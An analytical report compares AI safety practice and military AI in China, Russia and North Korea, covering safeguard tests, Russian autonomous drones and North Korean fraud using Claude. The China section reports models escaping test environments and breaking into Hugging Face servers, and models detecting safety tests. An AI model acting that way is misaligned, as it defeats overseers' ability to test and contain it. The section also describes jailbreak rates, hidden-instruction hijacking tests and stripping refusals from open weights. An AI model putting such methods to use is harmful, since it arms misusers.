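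China may later pass a binding law on loss of control. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that officials have announced plans for legislation covering AI's full life cycle. Until there is a text, nobody can tell whether the law will cover unreleased models or the armed forces. It may take a long time, since the State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law and officials were still announcing plans in November 2026.

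### What the companies do

For years, Chinese developers published very little about safety. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. The figure probably makes the industry look somewhat worse than it was, because it counts a minor variant the same as a flagship model.

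Several companies changed their safety practices in the autumn of 2026. Tencent published an 81-page system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Hy4. It included third-party evaluations of the gravest risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Zhipu (Z.ai) reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.

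Tencent and Moonshot also tried to make their models worse at hacking. According to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026), Tencent filtered Hy4's training data to remove material on reverse engineering, penetration testing and developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). Moonshot had limited its newest model's offensive abilities a month earlier. These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders would have to compare the models with unfiltered versions to know how much ability the filtering removed.

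Companies made voluntary promises earlier. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments drafted by a state-backed industry alliance. Zhipu had signed international commitments in Seoul that May. A promise to test models is hard to check when the company publishes no results, and the 3.6% figure suggests that most signatures led to little visible change.

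Research institutes were ahead of the companies on safety measures. Shanghai AI Lab (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, sorted models into green, yellow and red zones, where yellow calls for stronger precautions and red for a halt. The lab could not rule out that most of the models it tested belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. A coalition of Chinese institutions also set up the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call it pivotal for China's governance of frontier AI but expect it to face substantial obstacles at home.

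The table compares the leading companies in the two countries.

| Practice | US developers | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds for dangerous abilities | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have them. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "critical" cyber threshold, as Chen reports | Shanghai AI Lab has them. The companies' autumn announcements describe precautions for particular models |
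| Safety report with a major model | Routine | Rare until autumn 2026 |
| Tests by outsiders | British and US government institutes, and private testers | Third parties hired by Tencent and DeepSeek; foreign institutes after release |
| Limits on help with hacking | Mainly refusals, and filters on the company's servers | Refusals; Tencent and Moonshot also reduced the ability itself |
| Disclosure of failures | Anthropic disclosed four cases of Claude models entering outside systems without permission, according to Chen | No comparable disclosure is known |
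| Access to weights | Strongest models closed | Mostly published; Alibaba keeps its strongest model closed |

American practice is better in most rows, and the row on failures may matter most. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI told the public. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, and the testers reported it. A Chinese company might have had a similar accident in its own laboratory without anyone outside hearing of it.

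### What outside tests found

CAISI's first large evaluation of Chinese models, published in September 2025, covered three from DeepSeek. When given a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, the most secure of the three answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. According to an article in Just Security, CAISI's reports since then have consistently shown weak safeguards in Chinese models.

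The newer results are more mixed. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI gave the model 30 obviously malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit development tasks without the malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

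GLM-5.2's refusals therefore depend heavily on the user admitting to bad intentions. That is a poor way to stop criminals, but a stricter filter would also hinder people defending against attacks. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because more tightly restricted American models were less useful.

CAISI also tried to hijack the model by hiding malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that it had to process. None of the publicly available attacks worked. The model withstood CAISI's own automated attacks longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American models. Z.ai had published no results on safeguards or hijacking, so its customers first got them from an American agency.

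DeepSeek's model did much worse in a private test. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro blocked every direct harmful request, but attacks needing little skill succeeded 98 to 100% of the time.

In July 2026, the UK's AISI and the US's CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-defended one. But the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the weights.

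Chinese institutions test domestic models too. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, found that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher, or three times as often, when testers tried to induce it, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Without the starting rate, this could be a rise from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%. Thorbecke also reports that researchers at a Shanghai laboratory linked to Fudan University examined five prominent open-weight models and could already measure some of the factors that could contribute to a loss of control.

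CAISI has a stake in these results. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls against Chinese companies, and the Just Security article that cites its work calls for direct action "to degrade China’s AI developers". The GLM-5.2 test also favoured the American models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may add to its public service, and compared it with American models whose filters were on. The test fairly represents what someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets, but it may understate the safety of Z.ai's service.

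Bias probably does not explain the main finding. CAISI reported GLM-5.2's strengths, a British institute co-signed the Kimi K3 result, and a private organisation got the worst results for DeepSeek using DeepSeek's official service. Chinese researchers have also found weaknesses in Chinese models.

A more serious limit on tests in both countries is that models can sometimes tell they are being tested and behave differently. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports an evaluation in which Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on a measure of this, GLM-5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, an American model, scored highest, at nearly 80%. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly all the tests with published numbers also concern misuse, so they provide little evidence about whether a Chinese model would resist its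 own developer's control.

### Why published weights let users remove safeguards

The filters around a chatbot are separate programs on the company's servers, so the only safeguard included when someone downloads the weights is the model's own tendency to refuse.

Developers usually train a model to refuse requests late in training, after it has acquired its knowledge. A user with the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing, or find the internal activity associated with refusal and suppress it. Both methods can leave the model's knowledge intact. CAISI did not test models altered in these ways, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models.

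The developer also cannot repair a copy that someone has already downloaded. If OpenAI finds a new jailbreak, it can change the model on its own servers that day. DeepSeek can do the same for its website, but the old weights remain on other people's computers.

This makes Tencent's filtering of training data more interesting than another refusal. Users can remove a model's refusals, but they can't extract knowledge it never acquired. Someone with the right data could still teach the model the missing skills, and a large military cyber unit presumably has that data, while a petty criminal may not. Filtering could therefore make Chinese models safer for the world without restricting the PLA much.

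### The argument inside China

The foreign ministry's "fearmongering" reply of 14 September 2026 answered a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026). The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, did not say that loss of control was imaginary. On the same day, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the standards committee released Framework 3.0, which includes a passage on recursive self-improvement.

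State media were more hostile to the slowdown. Global Times said the American executives wanted market dominance, and quoted the Beijing analyst Zhang Xiaorong as saying that they wanted to move "from racers to rule-setters". Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that established companies could absorb the cost of audits and safety tests more easily than newcomers. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts say that the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse share the aim of containing China. They have a point about Amodei, whose essay called for both slower development and tighter chip controls. A Chinese official could fully accept the safety argument and still reject the combined proposal.

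The Party press has published conflicting views on the danger of AI. In June 2026, Yang Jianlei's article in Hongqi Wengao, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, the more we need what?"), called AI a production tool without consciousness or values of its own and blamed panic about it on ignorance of the technology. A month later, after the Hugging Face break-in, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?") described a growing view that the risk was real. Zhong also criticized America's market-led policy for putting too little emphasis on safety.

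The strongest warning appeared on 16 November in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals humans don't expect and might even threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read the essay as the journal's own view. The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst".

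The warning is a short passage in an essay with many other complaints, including one about American export controls. The recommendations, reprinted in Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), include red lines and permanent human control over AI, but not slowing its development. The essay proposes that countries first cooperate on less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health, and that each regulate AI in its own way.

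One can read all this as political positioning. The warnings make China look responsible, the blame falls on America, and the proposed remedies would give a larger role to bodies such as the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. The standards committee also publishes its framework with a full English translation, so it clearly wants foreign readers.

But China's stated concern about loss of control seems to be more than a bargaining position. The framework included loss of control two years before Amodei called for slower development, and the agent guidelines place demands on Chinese developers that do nothing to embarrass Washington. Beijing also has a selfish reason to worry because, as Thorbecke argues, a party obsessed with control has little incentive to let autonomous machines operate unchecked. Governments often use real fears as bargaining positions, so evidence of one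 motive isn't necessarily evidence against the other.

Beijing's concern about safety is probably real, but it ranks below development. So far Beijing has given up little for safety, and that is a better guide to its priorities than what it publishes. No Chinese regulator is publicly known to have delayed a model over concerns about loss of control. Tencent announced that a preview version of Hy4 had helped to improve its own training methods in "an early-stage recursive self-improvement loop", the process that worried the standards committee. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", although its co-founder Tang Jie has said that making such systems safe will take international cooperation.

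### How restricted the civilian side is

Chinese developers have for years faced tighter limits on political content than their American competitors. On loss of control and weapons misuse, the state has mostly just stated aims. The guidelines for agents go further, but there is little public evidence of how strictly they are enforced. A life-cycle law could change this assessment if it covered models before release.

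None of this makes the earlier assessment of the PLA's own rules more favorable, although a general who uses a commercial model is still limited by the gaps its developer left in the training data.

Chinese developers use safeguards, and some of them work against careless or unskilled users. They are weaker than those on leading American models, especially once someone has downloaded the weights. Most of the improvement came in the past few months, and it is too early to assume either that it will last or that it is for show.

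Outsiders have begun testing Chinese models, helped by the published weights. They still lack access before release with freedom to publish unfavorable results. The framework would combine companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, and Chinese standards allow developers to hire outside assessors. But China has not proposed permanent independent monitors inside its AI companies, and a developer that pays for a test may also be able to decide who sees the result.

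## Judging the evidence on Russia

Russia keeps much of its military planning secret, including its ten-year armament programme, so the main evidence is hardware from weapons recovered in Ukraine. Engineers there take the weapons apart, photograph the circuit boards and sometimes read the software. Nearly all of this evidence, which has almost no equivalent in the public record on China, comes from Ukrainian officials and military intelligence, who are fighting Russia and have an interest in tighter controls on the chips it imports.

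### The tasks a drone can take over from its pilot

Attack drones in Ukraine usually either follow a pilot's commands, sent by radio or fibre-optic cable, or fly to coordinates entered before launch. Jamming cuts the radio link and blocks satellite navigation, so developers have been moving the pilot's tasks onto the drone.

| Task | What the drone does | What a person still does | Russian examples |
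|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating without satellites | Compares its camera's view with stored images of the ground | Chooses the target and the route | Geran-4, Geran-5, Molniya, V2U |
| Locking on in the last stretch | Follows an object in the picture and steers into it | Picks the object | Molniya, Lancet |
| Recognising targets | Marks objects that resemble those it was trained on | Approves the attack | ZALA's reconnaissance drones |
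| Choosing targets unaided | Attacks an object that fits, without asking | Sets the area and the kind of object | V2U, some Molniyas |

Steering by camera dates back to the American Tomahawk cruise missile of the 1980s, according to a study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and the Ukrainian outlet AIN (2026). Russia's Kh-101 missile steers this way using a unit that weighs about 20 kilograms. A newer Russian module called Susanin needs only a computer the size of a credit card, which costs about $100 according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*.

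The software can lock on to a target without identifying it. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how this works on the Molniya, a cheap plane made of foam and plywood. The operator marks a target, and the software follows that moving patch of contrast, whether it is a tank or a bus, even if jamming cuts the link.

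Recognizing a target requires a neural network trained on example pictures, and more computing power. Russian wreckage has repeatedly contained the Jetson Orin, a module that the American company Nvidia sells for robots at a few hundred dollars. To make a drone with this module attack on its own, the developer only has to remove the step at which a person approves the attack. Molfar and AIN argue that cheap drones make this tempting because large numbers compensate for an error rate of even 25%, but that calculation leaves out what the drones hit by mistake.

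### What Ukrainian engineers found in the V2U

The V2U is a small plane with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. The ones Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems, through which an operator could reach them. Those from October and November had no modem or other outside link. They carried a Jetson Orin on a Chinese circuit board and reportedly ran YOLOv5, a free image-recognition network. Bondar concludes from this, and from how the drones behaved in flight, that Russia "has likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat".

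The inference that a drone picks its own targets depends on several pieces of evidence together. Without a modem, nobody can steer the drone or approve its target after launch, but the same is true of an old-fashioned missile flying to fixed coordinates. A powerful computer might only be there for navigation, and Bondar warns that such components do not by themselves confirm autonomy. If a drone has no modem but carries a computer able to recognise objects and a neural network trained to do so, it seems likely that it picks its own targets, because the combination is otherwise hard to explain.

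The reports of how the drones behave are weaker evidence. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. But the drones that Ukraine intercepted over the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have been involved. Bondar also suggests that V2Us recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, which would let them fly as a group without radio, but acknowledges that this is an inference from images.

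The CSIS report says that Russia keeps developing and deploying the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". It gives no count of victims, and the May 2025 incident is the closest it comes to describing a specific case. In August 2026 Bondar described a different strike, discussed below, as the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Both statements can be true if the earlier victims were injured rather than killed, or if nobody could prove that the drone had chosen them. The continued deployment is better documented than the casualties. Russia went on using the V2U for months and removed the part that would have let a person intervene.

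### Whether the revolution had arrived

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), another Washington think tank, was much more sceptical. Its June 2025 paper, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, held that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. Its main Russian example was the Lancet, a drone that loiters over an area and then dives onto a target. The Lancet's automatic lock-on had reportedly malfunctioned in late 2023 and early 2024. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Both armies had meanwhile turned to drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, which resist jamming without AI.

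Claims about the Lancet still deserve doubt. Its maker, ZALA Aero, publicised a strike on a fast Ukrainian sea drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked like a human pilot's.

The two think tanks disagree less than their headlines suggest. ISW also described an unnamed Russian drone with coloured wings, a Jetson module and a 3-kilogram warhead, which selected targets and needed no operator to authorise the strike. This is almost certainly the V2U. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in tests, or 900 to 1,500 a month. Bondar cites reports of about 400 Lancet launches and 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in September 2025. If these figures are right, the experimental drone was already flying more often than the Lancet, one of Russia's best-known weapons. "Not at scale" was a fair description given the huge number of drones in the war, but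 the technology was further along than the phrase implies.

### Petrol stations, and the first documented deaths

In the spring of 2026 Russia began hitting petrol stations in Kharkiv. The mayor counted 15 drone attacks on 11 stations in one week and blamed V2U drones, according to Gwara Media's *Russia attacks 11 gas stations in Kharkiv over week, mayor says* (2026). Some of the drones fell nearby without exploding. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, reported damage to five stations on 1 May and six the next day.

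Officials were more careful about saying the drones used AI. Ukrinform's *Strikes on gas stations in Kharkiv and Chuhuiv* attributes the V2U identification to preliminary data from prosecutors, and Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian morning drone strike on five districts in Kharkiv* (2026) reports only that the drones were likely V2Us and may have had AI. Petrol stations are also fixed targets with publicly available coordinates, so hitting one does not show that a drone recognised it.

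The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is much better. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station there and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026) reported the investigators' findings in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. An operator had sent the drone to that particular station. It was meant to choose its exact target, probably propane tanks, by itself near the end of the flight, but it hit a wall first.

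Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026) explains why the investigators think the drones were autonomous. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and about six flew together without transmitting a radio signal. The Jetson module was unencrypted, so experts could see the stored terrain images and the code, which they said listed the kinds of object to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that modules in two other recovered drones were Jetson Orins. But the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article, and only the Ukrainian side has described the code.

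This drone counts as an autonomous weapon, but people chose the petrol station as its target. Local air defence officials say that Russia has been aiming its test drones at pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. A human pilot with the same orders might have killed more people or fewer. The deaths are at least as much evidence of weak limits on the people who give the orders as of a danger in the software.

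By September, Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare expert who advises Ukraine's president, was saying that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in the use of AI drones. Ukraine had started earlier and has tested its own autonomous drones, but he told an interviewer quoted by Gwara Media (2026) that Russia had put AI on its cheapest drone "across the entire frontline". A month earlier, The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) judged that Ukraine still had an edge. Neither source gives a count of AI drones that would settle the disagreement.

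### How much the Geran-4 does by itself

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with the Geran, its version of the Iranian Shahed long-range drone. Accounts of the new Geran-4 differ. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed* says that it detects and strikes targets on its own. The Molfar and AIN study says only that it uses the Susanin module to navigate.

Much of what outsiders report about the other variants comes from Beskrestnov. The Strategist cites him as saying that a model called the Geran Seeker recognises targets and guides itself in the last stretch of its flight. Yet in September he said it was a matter of time before Shaheds used neural networks to identify targets. He may have been distinguishing a few advanced drones from the whole fleet. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 15, 2026* (2026) quotes Ukraine's sanctions commissioner,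 who cited American efforts to stop the supply of AI modules as a reason the technology had not spread further.

Kryzhanivska reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance. One Ukrainian analyst counted 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent at the city in daylight over 48 hours, and believes that Russia is using Kyiv as a test range for camera guidance, with residents' videos showing what the drones hit. This would explain why Russia attacked in daylight, but it is still a guess about motive. There is good evidence that the drones navigate autonomously, but not that a Geran-4 chooses its own targets.

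### Cheap parts and quick trials

Russia's national AI strategy, updated in 2024, names the United States and China as the leaders and does not aim to match them. Russian developers mostly adapt models that others have published, including the American Llama and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek. The state plans to increase computing capacity roughly fourteenfold by 2030. It also plans drone factories, test ranges and drone lessons in schools.

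State planning has produced some expensive disappointments. In 2021 Kronshtadt, a company that depends on defence contracts, announced a combat drone that would direct a swarm of ten smaller ones. Three years later the company was still showing only a new airframe, and by August 2025 industry observers expected it to go bankrupt. Bondar found no evidence that its swarms had reached the front.

Civilian firms and volunteers have done better. ZALA developed software called IRRA to spot faults in pipelines and other energy infrastructure, and a Lancet operator has described an AI aid called "Ira" that takes over during the final approach. Bondar infers that they are the same program. Volunteers designed the Molniya drone in garages, and the state paid for mass production after the drone had worked in combat. The first version reportedly cost about $300, and the best-equipped one costs about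 $5,000. Even at the higher price, the 2,200 Molniyas launched in a month would cost $11 million, while 400 Lancets would cost $20 million at the usual estimate of $50,000 each.

The Defence Ministry has copied this way of working. Its Rubicon centre, founded in August 2024, is both a combat unit and a school, so the people who try a new drone at the front also teach others to use it. ISW warned in 2025 that the Kremlin's growing control over volunteers might stifle the groups that had done much of the inventing, but the AI Molniyas appeared anyway.

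The electronics in Russia's drones are foreign. In a Ukrainian database of recovered parts, Bondar identified 705 drone components that could support AI. American companies had made 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory. The count includes every processor that could in theory run AI software, so many of these parts may have served other purposes. Chinese companies made less than 9% of the total, but China is the main route by which Western chips reach Russia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that an Nvidia Jetson Orin module from a new Russian cruise missile was made in March 2025, long after the West had restricted such exports. Nvidia says that it does not sell the module in Russia and cannot track what resellers do with it.

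Some Russians also use American models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse of Claude that the company had detected and disrupted since December 2025. Two of the six weapons cases were Russian, and one of these involved freelancers working on an autonomous swarm of kamikaze drones, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Midnight Blizzard, a group that Washington links to Russia's foreign intelligence service, allegedly used AI to build a system that rewrote its malware until security software no longer detected it.

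### Faked victories and cloned newspapers

In the summer of 2026, Russian military bloggers and some army units began posting videos of soldiers raising flags in Ukrainian villages that Russia had not captured. ISW's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) counted at least 35 suspected fakes: eight in June, 13 in July and 14 in August. Detection software identified at least ten of them as AI-altered with high confidence. The makers added invented soldiers to real footage of the villages, so the usual check of matching the landscape to a map confirms the location without detecting the fake. The software's results suggest that the makers used two commercial video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Seedance, which is made by the Chinese company ByteDance.

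ISW thinks the videos reflect a grassroots habit rather than a centralised programme, although official channels posted some of them. They may have been meant partly for Russian generals. Units were under pressure to meet the Kremlin's deadlines, and a source close to one army grouping claimed that its commander had dismissed two officers after their regiment published a fake. If the claim is true, the army punishes some misuse of AI, at least when the army itself is misled.

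The campaigns aimed at foreigners are better organised. In the Doppelgänger operation, Russian operators cloned the websites of newspapers such as Le Monde and Der Spiegel and filled the copies with false stories. They used generative AI to mass-produce text and images, according to Frontliner. Poda (2026), in *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine*, reports that the European Union sanctioned the Social Design Agency, the Russian firm behind the operation, in November 2026. From 2022 to 2024, Russia's security service, the FSB, directed a separate operation in which a bot farm used AI to make about 1,000 accounts on X look like those of real Americans, in order to spread pro-Russian stories and sway American opinion.

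The grade for AI in influence operations is "fielded". How much the campaigns changed anyone's mind is much less clear.

### What Russia says it will limit

Bondar notes that Russian officials have argued for minimal restrictions on developing fully autonomous weapons, whereas China has repeatedly stressed international limits. Even in its stated position, Russia therefore accepts fewer limits than China, whose own proposal is narrow.

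Russia's government published a draft AI law in March 2026 that would take effect in September 2027. It covers user rights, liability for harm and a role for the security services in certifying AI systems, but exempts defence and security. Bondar calls military AI development in Russia "unconstrained". That goes a little too far, because an exemption from a civilian law doesn't show that the armed forces have no rules of their own. But Bondar's survey of Russian decrees, strategies and draft laws mentions no military rule on when a person must approve an attack.

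Russia's hardware is more informative than its official documents. Once a V2U drone without a modem is launched, nobody can recall it or veto its choice of target. Any Russian rule that requires human approval must therefore exempt such drones, count the decision to launch as approval, or go unenforced. Analysts of the PLA have no comparable evidence.

In November 2025 President Vladimir Putin insisted that defence use only AI developed in Russia. At the time, Ukraine was recovering Russian V2U drones that contained American processors.

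### A verdict in two halves

In narrow battlefield AI, Russia has fielded large numbers of drones that navigate by camera and lock onto targets. The V2U also counts as "fielded" for choosing targets unaided, though outsiders rely on Ukrainian experts' analysis of its software. The Molniya that chooses targets has at least been "tested" on an inhabited city, and would count as "fielded" if Beskrestnov is right about the front line. The claim that Russian drones coordinate in swarms without radio is still an inference.

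Frontier models are a stated aim in Russia, where a presidential commission created in February 2026 is supposed to produce domestic large language models. T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025) describes Russia as lagging in both language models and supercomputers and putting military uses first.

"Unrestricted" describes Russia's battlefield AI better than China's. No law is expected to cover it, no developer could deny the army the free software in the V2U, and the only outsiders known to examine the weapons are the Ukrainians who collect the wreckage. The danger to people in Kharkiv and Zaporizhzhia comes from a free neural network and a module that costs a few hundred dollars, so Western limits on training frontier models would neither remove nor worsen it, but controls on chip resale might reduce it.

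## Judging the evidence on North Korea

Outsiders can take apart the wreckage of Russian weapons and read Chinese procurement tenders, but they have little evidence of either kind for North Korea. Most reports about its military AI originate with the Korean Central News Agency (KCNA), the state news service. The evidence that North Koreans use foreign AI models for fraud and hacking is much better, because the companies that run those models can see what users ask for.

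### Attack drones with unexplained AI

In November 2024, according to state media, North Korean leader Kim Jong Un ordered mass production of suicide attack drones, which crash into a target and explode. He oversaw tests of versions equipped with AI in March 2025, and that September called AI a top priority in modernising weapons. This timeline comes from AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026). *North Korea's Risky Bet on Military AI* (Vu, 2026) describes how the ruling party's latest congress extended the plan to every branch of the armed forces, including the one that handles nuclear missiles.

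On 29 October 2026, Kim visited a drone exhibition and said putting high-level AI into unmanned weapons should come first. He also announced steps to expand drone technology, but KCNA did not specify them, according to ABC News' *North Korea's Kim calls for rapid expansion of drone technology* (2026).

KCNA has not explained what the AI in these drones does. It might use a camera to steer along a route that a person chose, or it might choose its own targets, and only the second would make the drone an autonomous weapon. One photograph from October seems to show a drone hitting a military vehicle and exploding, but a pilot could have steered it by radio, or a simple autopilot could have flown it to the coordinates of a parked vehicle.

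South Korea's military detected about ten short-range ballistic missiles on the day of the exhibition, so some of the weapons display certainly took place. South Korea's Unification Ministry said the North had never before held an exhibition only for drones. Neither statement is evidence about software. No independent journalists could attend, but analysts who studied the photographs identified a tailless stealth drone and racks of small loitering munitions. They also noticed mock targets resembling South Korean howitzers and American tanks, which are good evidence of whom North Korea expects to fight. A photograph of a drone's exterior doesn't show whether it contains an AI processor.

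North Korea also has reasons to exaggerate. AsiaOne quotes Lim Eul-chul, a South Korean professor, as saying the display was meant to rule out talks with Seoul. ABC News suggests the recent weapons tests were probably meant to gain leverage for talks with Washington. Drones that looked impressive would serve either purpose, whether or not their AI worked.

### What North Korean scientists have published

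Outsiders can check North Korea's published AI research. The country's scientists have worked on AI since the 1990s, often on civilian problems such as droughts and air pollution. The 2024 survey *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, published by 38 North, a website that specialises in the country, also found companies advertising phones that recognise faces and security cameras that use neural networks.

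A second survey, 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), searched a database of peer-reviewed literature for about 800 AI-related terms. It found 161 North Korean publications from 2017 to 2023, ranking the country 145th out of 160. China published about 860,000. Roughly 70 of the 161 had Chinese co-authors, despite a 2016 UN resolution that prohibits scientific cooperation with North Korea. The survey found no indication that these collaborations had direct military applications.

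The count is a poor measure of military work. It includes some papers that only use common statistical methods, and it leaves out North Korea's domestic journals. One of those journals, Information Science, published the clearest military example in either survey, a 2022 paper on wargaming.

The paper uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions in a simulation and learns to repeat those that earn a high score. The score had three parts: whether the program won the battle, what share of its shells hit the enemy, and how much of the battle it survived. This scoring suggests that the simulated battle was a small artillery duel. In an invented example, a program that fired 20 shells, hit the enemy with five and lasted 30 minutes of a 40-minute battle would get 0.25 for accuracy and 0.75 for survival. 38 North calls the current simulations "embryonic" but thinks North Korea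 may want to develop them for real planning, partly because the paper cites a Chinese military researcher's work on air combat.

The paper's lead author also appears to have published on transfer learning, which means retraining an existing model for a new task. This needs much less data and computing power than training a model from scratch. A foreign model that recognises objects from the air could, in theory, be retrained to recognise South Korean tanks.

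### What Russia could add

Since October 2024 North Korea has sent more than 16,000 personnel to help Russia in its war against Ukraine. South Korean intelligence believes that they gained experience in drone and electronic warfare, but there is no good public evidence that Russia has given North Korea AI software. Such a transfer would be easy to hide. The Russian drones that choose targets use free software and a small commercial computer, so North Korea would not need a large data centre to copy them.

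Vu expects North Korea to train its target recognition on battlefield data from Ukraine, but Russia decides how much to share. The data would also be of limited use to the navy and air force, because the war has been fought mostly on land. Even for the army, trench warfare across a huge country is a poor model for Korea, where Seoul is 50 kilometres from the border.

A drone that can recognise a tank must still be sent to where the tanks are, and the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026) judges that North Korea probably lacks the complex targeting infrastructure needed for precision strikes. It also notes that North Korean missiles performed poorly in Ukraine until Russian upgrades made them more accurate and reliable. Russian help has therefore already fixed one North Korean weakness and could fix others.

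### Chips, power and a nuclear worry

Training a large model would be harder for North Korea. Vu argues that export controls keep it from getting enough advanced chips, despite some smuggling, and that it lacks the electricity for data centres. In 2024 it generated only 4.2% as much electricity as South Korea. But the electricity argument seems too strong. South Korea generates roughly 600 terawatt-hours a year, so North Korea generates about 25 terawatt-hours, or an average of nearly 3 gigawatts. A government that puts weapons first could set aside enough for a modest data centre, so chips are probably the tighter limit.

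Vu worries most about a nuclear risk that requires very little computing power. North Korea threatens to use nuclear weapons first, and its doctrine gives field commanders some authority to launch them. It might go further and let software launch a missile that has lost contact with the leadership, so that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation. The software could then mistake a temporary communications failure for an attack on the leadership.

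There is no public evidence that North Korea is building AI into its nuclear command. Vu infers the danger from the country's doctrine and its stated plans for AI. But a weak AI system would be more dangerous here than a good one, so North Korea's technical backwardness is not reassuring. The statement by Xi and Biden on human control of nuclear weapons does not bind Kim, and Vu wants any future arms control agreement with North Korea to address the problem.

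### Jobs obtained with foreign models

For years, North Korean IT workers have posed as Americans to get remote jobs at Western technology companies. They earn money for the government and sometimes steal data. Axios' *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT accounts linked to North Korean IT worker fraud* (2025) reports that the schemes affect nearly every company in the Fortune 500, the largest American firms by revenue.

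Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published that August, gives the most detailed account of how these workers use AI. It breaks down what they did with its Claude model:

| Activity | Share of use |
|---|---|
| Building the parts of websites and apps that users see | 61% |
| General programming | 26% |
| Preparing for job interviews | 10% |
| Server-side programming | 3% |

About 80% of the use was consistent with the user already having a job. Anthropic concluded that the workers could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without the model. In one example it reconstructed, a user asks what a smiley emoticon means.

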